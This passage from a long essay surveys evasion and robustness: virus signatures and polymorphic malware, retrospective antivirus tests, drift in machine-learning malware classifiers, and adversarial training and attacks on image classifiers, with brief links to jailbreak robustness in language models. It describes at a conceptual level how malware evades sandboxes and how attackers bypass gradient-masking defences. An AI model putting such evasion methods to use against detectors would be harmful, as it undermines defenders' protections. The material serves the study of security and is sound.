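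A well-chosen signature caused very few false positives. Each byte has 256 possible values, so if programs consisted of random bytes, a particular sequence of 10 would appear by chance in about one of every 10²⁰ stretches of 8 kilobytes. Real programs are less random because they share a lot of code, but the researcher could choose a sequence that legitimate software was unlikely to contain. However, the match had to be exact, so if a virus writer changed one byte of the sequence, the scanner would class the new version as clean, even if the virus worked just as before.

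### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

Virus writers soon exploited this with encrypted viruses. Such a virus has a body, which does the copying and any damage, and a short routine that decrypts the body when the program runs. Each time the virus spreads, it encrypts the body with a different key. Nachenberg illustrated this by shifting letters along the alphabet. A shift of one turns VIRUS into WJSVT, and a shift of two turns it into XKTWU. A signature taken from the body of one copy therefore does not match the next copy.

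The decryption routine had to be readable for the virus to start, and it stayed the same in every copy. Researchers took their signatures from the routine instead, so one signature covered all the copies, whatever their keys. But most of these routines were very small, many with only 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and the shorter signatures raised the risk of false positives and of mistaking one virus for another. Companies reduced both errors with a second check called x-raying. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to decrypt the virus's body and examine it, which often worked because most virus writers used simple encryption.

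Polymorphic viruses removed the last constant part of the file. They carry a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each infection. The routines all do the same job, but their instructions can be entirely different, and some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines. Antivirus companies responded by writing a separate program for each virus to detect code resembling its engine's output. Each program could take days or months to write. These programs also slowed the scanner, and they caused false positives because the more complex engines produced code that was hard to tell from legitimate software.

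Even a small share of missed copies could undo a scanner's protection. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a Symantec white paper by Ször and Ferrie, reports that in early tests on viruses built with one well-known mutation engine, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. If users replaced the detected files with clean backups, the missed copies kept spreading. Eventually, every program on the machine could carry a copy that the scanner did not recognize.

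### Generic decryption

Generic decryption, which several companies adopted in the mid-1990s, makes use of the fact that a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body before it can do anything. The body is the same in every infection, so a scanner that can wait for this moment can use an ordinary signature again. It works as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, which imitates a computer in software so that the program can't damage the real one.
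2. The emulator executes the program's instructions, starting with the first. In an infected file, these lead to the decryption routine, which writes the decrypted body into the emulator's memory.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed for known signatures.
4. If it finds one, it reports the virus. Otherwise, a control module decides how long to keep going before it classes the file as clean.

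The complexity of the encryption hardly mattered with this method, because the virus decrypted itself. False positives became rarer because the signature again came from the long, constant body. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine, but a researcher could now add detection for the resulting virus within minutes or hours.

The control module was the hardest part to design. Most files are clean, so the module has to decide when to stop the emulator even though it has found nothing. Nachenberg estimated that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. If the emulator stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could avoid detection by starting with a few instructions that do nothing. He compared the task to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another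 program will ever finish. Some viruses were also written for older processors, which an emulator built for a newer processor might not imitate correctly. Emulating every processor type would have meant running each file about 20 times.

Generic decryption also had a more basic limit, since it needs a constant virus body to find. Metamorphic viruses rewrite the body itself, for example by reordering its parts or replacing instructions with equivalent ones. Signatures can still detect some of them. Ször and Ferrie describe a virus that could arrange its 10 subroutines in any order, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 versions, but a scanner could still find it with a search string because the subroutines themselves didn't change. More complex metamorphic viruses have no constant part in the file or in memory, so researchers again had to write a separate detection program for each. If a company's scanner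 couldn't accept these programs through a database update, customers might wait weeks or months for a new version of the product.

The decrypted body looked like an invariant, in the sense used for harm metrics, because every polymorphic virus needed it to run. But it was an invariant only of the polymorphic design. A virus has to copy itself, but it can do so without containing any particular sequence of bytes.

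### Whether signatures were dead

In 2001, the research firm Gartner published the note *Signature-Based Virus Detection at the Desktop is Dying*, which advised companies to add other methods to signature scanners and eventually replace the scanners. That year's worms supported its case, because they spread around the world within hours, while antivirus vendors needed time to analyse a sample and distribute a signature. Vendors had once sent out new signatures every quarter and then every month. After two major outbreaks in 1999 and 2000, most moved to weekly updates, and by the middle of the decade some offered daily or even hourly ones, but a new worm could still spread unchecked until its signature arrived.

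The security company Kaspersky replied to Gartner in *Traditional antivirus solutions*, an article on its research site, Securelist. The company mainly argued that antivirus programs had never relied on signatures alone. They had long used emulation, and also heuristics, which count virus-like instructions in a file and raise an alarm above a threshold. By then, many also had generic definitions that covered a whole family of related viruses, including members created after the definition.

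Kaspersky also pointed out that the proposed replacements were prone to false positives. Behaviour blockers watch what a program does and stop suspicious actions, but erasing data or changing system settings can be legitimate. If the blocker asks the user to decide, many users will click "OK" every time, even when the action is malicious. Heuristics had a similar problem, and many companies turned them off by default.

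The most detailed defence of signatures is *‘Signatures are dead.’ ‘Really?’* (Papp, 2010), an article in the magazine Virus Bulletin by a developer at the Hungarian antivirus company VirusBuster. Papp argued that a modern signature was a flexible pattern, much like a wildcard search. It could skip a variable number of bytes, accept any of several values, or look for blocks of code close together in any order. One such pattern can match many versions of a virus. In a 2009 survey of VirusBuster's malware collection, three signatures accounted for nearly a million samples.

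That figure comes from malware the company already had, so it doesn't measure how much the same three signatures would have caught a month later. Papp acknowledged that broad patterns work better on new members of a known family than on completely new viruses. He also wrote that hundreds of thousands of malicious programs evaded signatures every day and that, as a purely reactive method, signatures were "no longer effective". He wanted to keep the pattern matching. VirusBuster had reused its matching engine to search logs of what a program did inside an emulator, and had a first version running within a week.

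By this point, the two sides agreed that fixed byte sequences missed new malware, and that patterns were still useful if they described something that changed more slowly than the bytes. The open question was how much new malware the broader methods would catch.

### Tests on frozen products

AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organization, measured this with retrospective tests. The testers stopped updating a set of antivirus products on a particular day, then tried them on malware that appeared afterwards. The products can't contain signatures for these files, so any detections must come from patterns or heuristics that generalize.

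AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010) ran 15 products, last updated on August 16, on 23,237 malicious files that first appeared between August 17 and 24. The products detected between 37% and 62% of the files, with an average of 54%. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) ran the same products, up to date and online, on 917,292 malicious files from the preceding weeks and months, and all 15 detected at least 96.6%. The table shows six of the products, with the number of harmless files each one flagged.

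| Product | Known malware, product updated | New malware, product frozen | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| G Data | 99.9% | 62% | 15 |
| Panda | 99.2% | 61% | 98 |
| F-Secure | 99.2% | 56% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 97.6% | 52% | 3 |
| Avast | 99.3% | 43% | 9 |
| PC Tools | 98.1% | 37% | 7 |

Scores on known malware did not predict scores on new malware well. Avast did slightly better than F-Secure on the known files but much worse on the new ones, even though the new files were at most about a week newer than the products. Some of the drop may be due to the lack of an internet connection in the second test, since eight of the 20 products in the first test could look files up on their companies' servers. The results may also make the industry look better than it is, because five companies chose not to appear in the retrospective report.

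A product can score well on new malware by flagging more files of every kind, as Panda's 98 false positives show. AV-Comparatives therefore lowered its ratings for products with many false positives. In an earlier round, covered in Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009), Avira detected the most new malware by a clear margin, but the top rating went to Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET, which balanced detection against false positives. The trade-off is not strict, since F-Secure came within six percentage points of the best product with only two false positives.

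AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) also ran any file that a frozen product had failed to detect, which gave behaviour blockers a chance to stop it. The twelve products tested protected against 47% to 99% of 1,463 new malicious files. Seven of them had also been in the 2010 test, and their average rose from 53% to 83%. The later test used different files and far fewer of them, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from watching behaviour. Microsoft's score rose from 52% to 53%, while Bitdefender's rose from 54% to 99%, with nine false positives.

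AV-Comparatives also had to account for Kaspersky's point about users who click "OK". Emsisoft's product blocked 777 files by itself and asked the user what to do about another 667. AV-Comparatives gave half credit for those 667, for a score of 76%. If every user had allowed them to run, the score would have been 53%.

Some companies objected that the tests were unfair because their products depended on an internet connection. AV-Comparatives called this a marketing excuse. Online databases mostly listed known malware, so a completely new file would usually not be in them. Even so, the series seems to have ended in 2015, since AV-Comparatives' own list, *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, has no later entry.

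AV-Comparatives' current tests use updated products. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) evaluated 20 of them on 10,000 recent malicious files in March 2026. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the files offline and 96.8% online. After the testers ran the files that the scans had missed, the average protection rate was 99.79%. Panda went from 56.1% offline to 99.17% by the last stage, but with 54 false positives, while Kaspersky reached 99.97% with two. Antivirus software is very good at stopping malware in circulation, but the testers had stopped collecting files at the beginning of February, so the companies had about a month to add each one to their databases. The results therefore can't be compared with those of the frozen products.

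### Classifiers trained on the future

By the 2010s, researchers were training classifiers to recognize malware from thousands of file features. The published scores were excellent, some close to the maximum. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) showed that many of these results depended on information no real product could have had at the time.

They measured performance with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the classifier flags:

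F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually estimated a malware classifier's performance by cross-validation, in which they divide their data at random into, say, ten parts and test each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. Random division mixes old and new malware, so if a family appeared in 2016, some of its members will probably end up in the training data, and the classifier can then recognize the others because they are similar. A real product in 2015 would have had no examples of that family.

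Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and re-tested two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. With the apps split randomly into training and test sets, the F1 scores were 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

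The proportion of malware also made a large difference. MaMaDroid's original paper reported a score of up to 0.99, but 86% of the apps in that test were malware, compared with perhaps 6 to 19% of Android apps in reality. A test set with few legitimate apps gives a classifier few chances to raise a false alarm, which increases its precision. On the new data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 when 90% of the apps were malware and the apps were split randomly into training and test sets. Its score fell to 0.83 with 10% malware, and to 0.32 when the training apps also had to predate the test apps.

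Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- In each test period, the malware and the legitimate apps must come from the same time. Otherwise the classifier may only learn to distinguish old apps from new ones.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

They also defined a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarizes how a score f holds up over N test periods:

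AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

If a classifier has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, and a neural network that used the same features had 0.64. The neural network did worse than Drebin in the first few months, but its performance declined more slowly. The two had scored about the same when the data were divided at random, so nobody would have known from the usual test which one to deploy for two years.

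Most of the errors were misses. Over the two test years, Drebin failed to detect 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 legitimate ones. MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and wrongly flagged only 274. The older signature scanners had also rarely flagged harmless programs but missed malware that had been changed.

Retraining helped, as it does with spam filters, but labelling new apps takes time. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month. When they labelled only the 1% of new apps about which the classifier was least certain, 709 in two years, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files by hand per day, so the 709 apps would take about nine days and the full set about 900. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently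 over time. Researchers still use the three rules and the AUT, for example in *DRMD* (2025), which trains a malware detector by reinforcement learning.

### Learned detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments help separate the effects of age, novelty and deliberate evasion. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a classifier based on decision trees on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every malicious file above every harmless one.

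The classifier scored 0.997 on the later files as a whole, so three months of ageing had little effect. It scored 0.899 when the only malware in the test came from 75 families that were absent from the training data. Joyce and colleagues also put together a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of the antivirus products had detected at first. The classifier tended to miss these too, scoring 0.572. Their age can't explain the result, because they came from the whole collection period, including the year of training data.

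Part of the drop to 0.572 is due to the lower proportion of malware, which affects this measure. Half of the files in the main test were malicious, compared with about 2% when Joyce and colleagues combined the challenge set with the harmless test files. The probability that the classifier rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one doesn't depend on that proportion. It fell from 99.7% to 95.4%, which still means about 15 times as many wrong rankings.

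The classifier in *EMBER2024* examined files without running them. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one based on behaviour. The behaviour reports came from sandboxes, isolated environments that run a program and record actions such as creating files or changing system settings. The data covered 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless Windows programs. The training programs dated from September 2019 or earlier, and the test programs from the following 12 months.

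Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read the reports on 4,307 malicious training programs and wrote 13,998 rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. Saul and colleagues then discarded every rule that flagged any of 7,006 harmless programs or failed technical checks, which left 8,648. This step was essential because the model, when it classified reports directly, caught 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. When the rules classified the clear cases and the model only the uncertain ones, the false positive rate was 0.24%.

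The table shows the share of malware that this system missed at the start and end of the test year, alongside the share missed by a decision-tree classifier that used only the files themselves.

| Detector and type of malware | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| File features, known families | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| File features, new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Behaviour rules, known families | 5.4% | 3.4% |
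| Behaviour rules, new families | 24.1% | 16.8% |

The file-based classifier was slightly better on known families at first, but a year later it was missing more than four times as many of them as before. The behaviour rules did not get worse in this way, and they missed fewer of the new families than the classifier did in 11 of the 12 months. One malicious program, from a family that first appeared in January 2020, was a new file and got past the file-based classifier. But it did some of the same things as three older families, so it triggered the rules that Gemini had written for them.

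Saul and colleagues attribute the difference to what an attacker has to change. Adding unused code alters a file's size and byte counts without affecting what the program does, and routine updates can change these features by accident. Finding a new way to stay on a computer after a restart takes much more work. Behaviour is therefore more stable than any property of the file, though malware authors can still change it.

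Trident, the full system, takes a majority vote among the file-based classifier, the rules and the language model. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and end of the year, while the file-based classifier's score fell from 0.975 to 0.91. Trident also had the lowest false positive rate, at 0.03%. It did about as well as a file-based classifier that was retrained every month with fresh labels.

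Gemini's training data might have included information about the older malware, so Saul and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with programs first seen in 2026. New rules caught 93.9% of 589 test programs, almost the same as before, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. The repeat did not test drift again, because the training and test programs came from the same period.

The malware in the year-long test was written before Trident existed, so none of it was designed to get past Trident. Hotmail's engineers had seen how little such historical tests can reveal about spammers who are free to respond. Malware authors already have a general way to counter behaviour-based detection, which is to make a program do nothing suspicious when it detects a sandbox. Most of the programs that the rules missed had very short behaviour reports because they had either avoided the sandbox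 in this way or crashed. The file-based classifier could still examine them, so Saul and colleagues kept it in the vote.

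## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Spammers and malware authors can change a message or a file in any way that keeps it working, so nobody can list their options in advance. Researchers who study image classifiers simplify the problem by specifying exactly which changes an attacker can make. They usually limit how much each pixel's value can change, then try to train a classifier that withstands every allowed change. These fixed rules make a defence easier to check, and researchers have repeatedly found classifiers that resisted the attack used in their training but few others.

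An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Random noise is much less effective, even when it changes the image far more. Adversarial examples also tend to transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model often fools others, so an attacker can prepare one without access to the target model.

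### The worst change within a limit

A linear classifier with three inputs is enough to show how small changes add up. Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, so

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃

and it answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. A picture of a cat with the inputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. This is its margin, the amount by which the score must fall before the label flips. Suppose the attacker can change each input by at most ε. The worst change lowers the first and third inputs by ε, because their weights are positive, and raises the second by ε. It reduces the score by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε.

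| Limit ε | Inputs after the worst change | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.80 | cat |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.10 | cat |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | −0.25 | dog |

A change of 0.2 per input shifts the score by 0.7, which is not enough to flip the label. A change of 0.3 shifts it by 1.05 and does flip it. The threshold is 0.8 / 3.5, or about 0.23 per input.

Because images have far more inputs, much smaller changes are enough. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. The usual limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If a linear classifier had 3,072 weights of size 0.1, the worst change within this limit would shift its score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly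 cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max objective:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. S is the set of allowed changes, and L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging change in S, and in the outer minimization, the developer looks for parameters that limit the damage from that change. The threat model consists of S and what the attacker knows about the model.

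If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack can succeed. For the linear classifier, the worst-case margin is exactly the original margin minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on this worst case therefore favours small weights, as in the second maximum-entropy filter that Lowd and Meek tested. For all but the smallest neural networks, finding the true worst case takes too long, so developers run an attack and train on the examples it finds. The loss on those examples is a proxy for the worst-case loss.

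### Training on a one-step attack

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each input would have to move to increase the loss, and then moves every input by the full ε at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst change. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step can miss the most damaging changes.

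Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used one-step attacks to train a large network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial. An ordinary network classified 78.4% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 27.2% when a one-step attack could change each colour value by up to 8. The adversarially trained network scored 77.6% on unaltered images and 74.5% under the attack, so training appeared to remove most of the accuracy loss this attack caused.

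Kurakin and colleagues then tried an attack that took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network, so almost all of its apparent robustness was specific to one-step attacks.

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on attacked images (88.7%) than on unaltered ones (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and it alters the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognize the alteration and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps. They also found it in an older network for recognizing handwritten digits, where it affected only 79 of 10,000 test images and nobody had noticed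 it.

This explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label. The paper described the leaking as a natural result of one-step training. In some of its measurements, gradients in the trained network were slightly negatively correlated, so a step meant to increase the loss could reduce it. Under either explanation, accuracy under attack no longer measured robustness.

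### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues still expected their network to resist attackers without access to it, because multi-step adversarial examples rarely transfer between models. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested this on the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A one-step attack computed on the network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while images from the same attack computed on a different, undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack understated the network's vulnerability.

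They then moved each image a short random distance before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within the same limit. The error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack did better than one that took two gradient steps, which means a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient close to the image.

A network can get a low loss on one-step attacks by becoming robust, so that no allowed change to an image causes a large loss. It can also do so through gradient masking, where the loss becomes so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction, while damaging changes still exist nearby. Both outcomes satisfy the training objective. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary network, and 7% on the adversarially trained one.

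Adversarial examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other models. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended network, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an ordinary network of the same design, so training had weakened the attack itself. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system maximizes its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

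As a remedy, they computed some of the training attacks on other networks that stay fixed, because the network in training can't weaken those attacks. They tested this with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For the larger of their two designs, the worst error rate over these held-out attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.4 percentage points. But the network still had little resistance to multi-step attacks computed on it directly.

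The defence came first of 70 in the opening round of a 2017 competition, and many later entries built on it. The final winner averaged 95.3% accuracy across all attacks, but its lowest accuracy against any one attack was 11.8%. Another entry never fell below 53.6%. The winner was therefore not the safest choice, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) studied how one-step training fails. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and tested them with a strong 50-step attack, restarted ten times from random points.

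| Attack used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under strong attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
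| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

In both failures, a reasonably robust network lost all its robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while its loss on the one-step attack stayed low. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. They suspected that the training examples were too uniform, because a full-size step from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε. The network could learn to be robust to those changes but not to the ones in between. When they attacked the failed networks with many small steps, the successful changes tended to lie in between.

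Wong and colleagues thought a random start worked because it spreads the training examples over the whole allowed range. They concluded that a weak attack can be good enough for training as long as its examples cover that range, though testing requires a strong one. They also found that a five-step attack on a single batch of training images is enough to detect the collapse. Stopping training when the collapse was detected left a network with 38.86% accuracy under attack instead of 0%.

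Later work found that the random start had limits. With the limit on the size of the change doubled to 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured 22.24% accuracy under attack for single-step training with a random start, compared with 30.65% for multi-step training. It also offered a different explanation of why the random start helps, which is that it makes the change smaller on average, and a single gradient step is more accurate over short distances. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only postponed the collapse, from the 20th epoch to the 70th. The random start worked in the short training runs of Wong and colleagues, but it did not remove the cause of the collapse.

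### Training on a multi-step attack

Mądry and colleagues chose a stronger attack for the inner maximum, projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every input a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If any input has moved by more than ε, bring it back to the limit.
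4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train on the result.

For CIFAR-10, the attack used in training took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack, and 46.8% under a different attack designed by other researchers. With ordinary training, the same network design scored 95.2% on unaltered images.

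This method worked better because PGD seems to come close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Any allowed change that was much more damaging would therefore have to be very hard to find by following gradients. The attack also ran against the current version of the network throughout training, so a defence that worked only against examples generated for earlier versions would not have kept the loss low.

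Mądry and colleagues presented the experimental evidence as support for their conjecture that a network that resists PGD will resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. To test this further, they published their code and invited others to attack their networks.

Robustness also required a large enough network. A small one trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, even though it could have learned to classify unaltered images. Repeatedly doubling its size fixed this and reduced the loss under attack. The protection was also specific to the training limit on how much an attack could change each pixel. On handwritten digits, whose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a network trained with a limit of 0.3 kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, but accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack's limit rose above 0.3.

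Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attacker.

### Retesting published defences

By 2018, researchers usually tested new defences with multi-step attacks, but a defence can also make these tests unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences meant to resist an attacker with full access to the model, all accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable, so a multi-step attack had no useful gradient to follow.

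Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these obstacles. Some defences clean the image with a process that has no gradient before passing it to the classifier. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the defence normally but compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

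These attacks stayed within the limits the defences' designers had set. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing four to 0% accuracy and the other two to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, about what they had reported. The cascade method, which trained on one-step examples plus multi-step examples from an earlier network, kept 15%, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much.

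Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence only hides its gradients. One is that transferred attacks work better than direct ones, as Tramèr and colleagues had seen. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can replace the whole picture. Mądry and colleagues had run all the tests on the list. But passing them doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because a defender has to rule out every attack that could work.

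Researchers later combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. It has no settings for the tester to choose, and one of the attacks doesn't use gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), its creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that published scores were often too high by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and excludes some types of defence that only obstruct gradients. It also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks on the listed models, because new defences could otherwise become fitted to AutoAttack.

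### Attacks outside the training set

All these scores apply only if the attacker keeps to the set S. Against attacks outside S, adversarial training often gives little protection and can make a model more vulnerable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simple statistical task to show how this can happen.

Each input in the task contains one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 90% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak clues, each a noisy number that averages 0.02 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

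An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.04 moves the sum of the weak clues by 400, from an average of 200 to −200. A classifier that uses the weak clues is then right only 2.3% of the time, while one that uses the strong clue is still right 90% of the time. A different attacker can change any of the clues, but by no more than 2 in total. That is enough to flip the strong clue whenever it is correct, but it moves the sum of the weak clues by at most 2. To resist either attack, a classifier has to rely on the clues that the other attack exploits. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average better than random guessing across the two attacks.

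They found a milder version of this conflict on CIFAR-10. One attack changed every colour value by up to 4/255. A second could make large changes to a few values, and a third rotated and shifted the image. The table shows a network's accuracy when the attacker picks the more damaging of two attacks for each image.

| Training | Small changes everywhere, or large changes to a few values | Small changes everywhere, or rotation and shifting |
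|---|---|---|
| Small changes everywhere | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Only the other attack in the pair | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without any conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on small changes alone gave 71.0% accuracy against small changes, but this protection hardly extended to the other attacks. Training on both attacks restored most of the missing protection, with a loss of about five percentage points. The true loss may be larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) noted that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks for these models, so a more thorough search might lower their accuracy figures.

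An attacker can also combine attacks. Tramèr and Boneh rotated each image by part of the allowed angle and used the rest of the budget for small pixel changes. The network that had scored 65.7% against the worse of the two separate attacks scored 56.0% against the combination. On handwritten digits, the same combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Both networks had trained on each attack separately but never on the combination. A refusal metric that scores each type of jailbreak separately would miss this kind of weakness.

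Multi-step training with PGD can also end in gradient masking, at least when the threat model contains several kinds of change. On handwritten digits, separate networks could each resist one of three kinds of pixel change, but a network trained on all three scored only about 50%. The network had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, which blocks small changes to a mostly black background. A larger change to a few pixels can cross the threshold, but the gradient is zero until it does, so PGD can't use it to find such a change. The network seemed to resist these larger changes until Tramèr and Boneh tested it with attacks that don't need gradients.

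A stricter test uses attacks that the developer did not anticipate. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to do this, with 18 new attacks that go beyond limits on pixel values. They found that the usual robustness scores did not capture how well models resisted these attacks, and that some other training strategies did better than standard adversarial training. MultiRobustBench, which *Auto-ART* describes, tested 16 defended models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, accuracy was below random guessing.

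### Overfitting to the training images

Even within its threat model, a network can be robust on its training images but vulnerable on new ones. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two attacks at once reached 100% accuracy on the training images, compared with 61 to 66% on test images under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the networks had memorized the training images because they could not learn features that withstood both attacks.

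In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described a related problem, now known as robust overfitting. After a certain point in multi-step training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this happens gradually and when the attack used in training is strong. Stopping training at the best point gave about as much robustness as almost all the refinements published since the work of Mądry and colleagues, so some of those refinements may have helped less than they appeared to.

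One reason for robust overfitting may be a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a simple statistical model in which one labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that also resists small changes to every input feature takes many more examples, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of features. This gap exists with any training method. About a quarter of the models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list use additional training data.

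For a language model, this means a large set of jailbreaks may not be enough if it covers only a few harmful requests. The model could learn to refuse those requests however they are disguised and still answer a new harmful request.

### Robustness scores and their cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four lists. The table shows the most robust model on each list and the best ordinary model for the same images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

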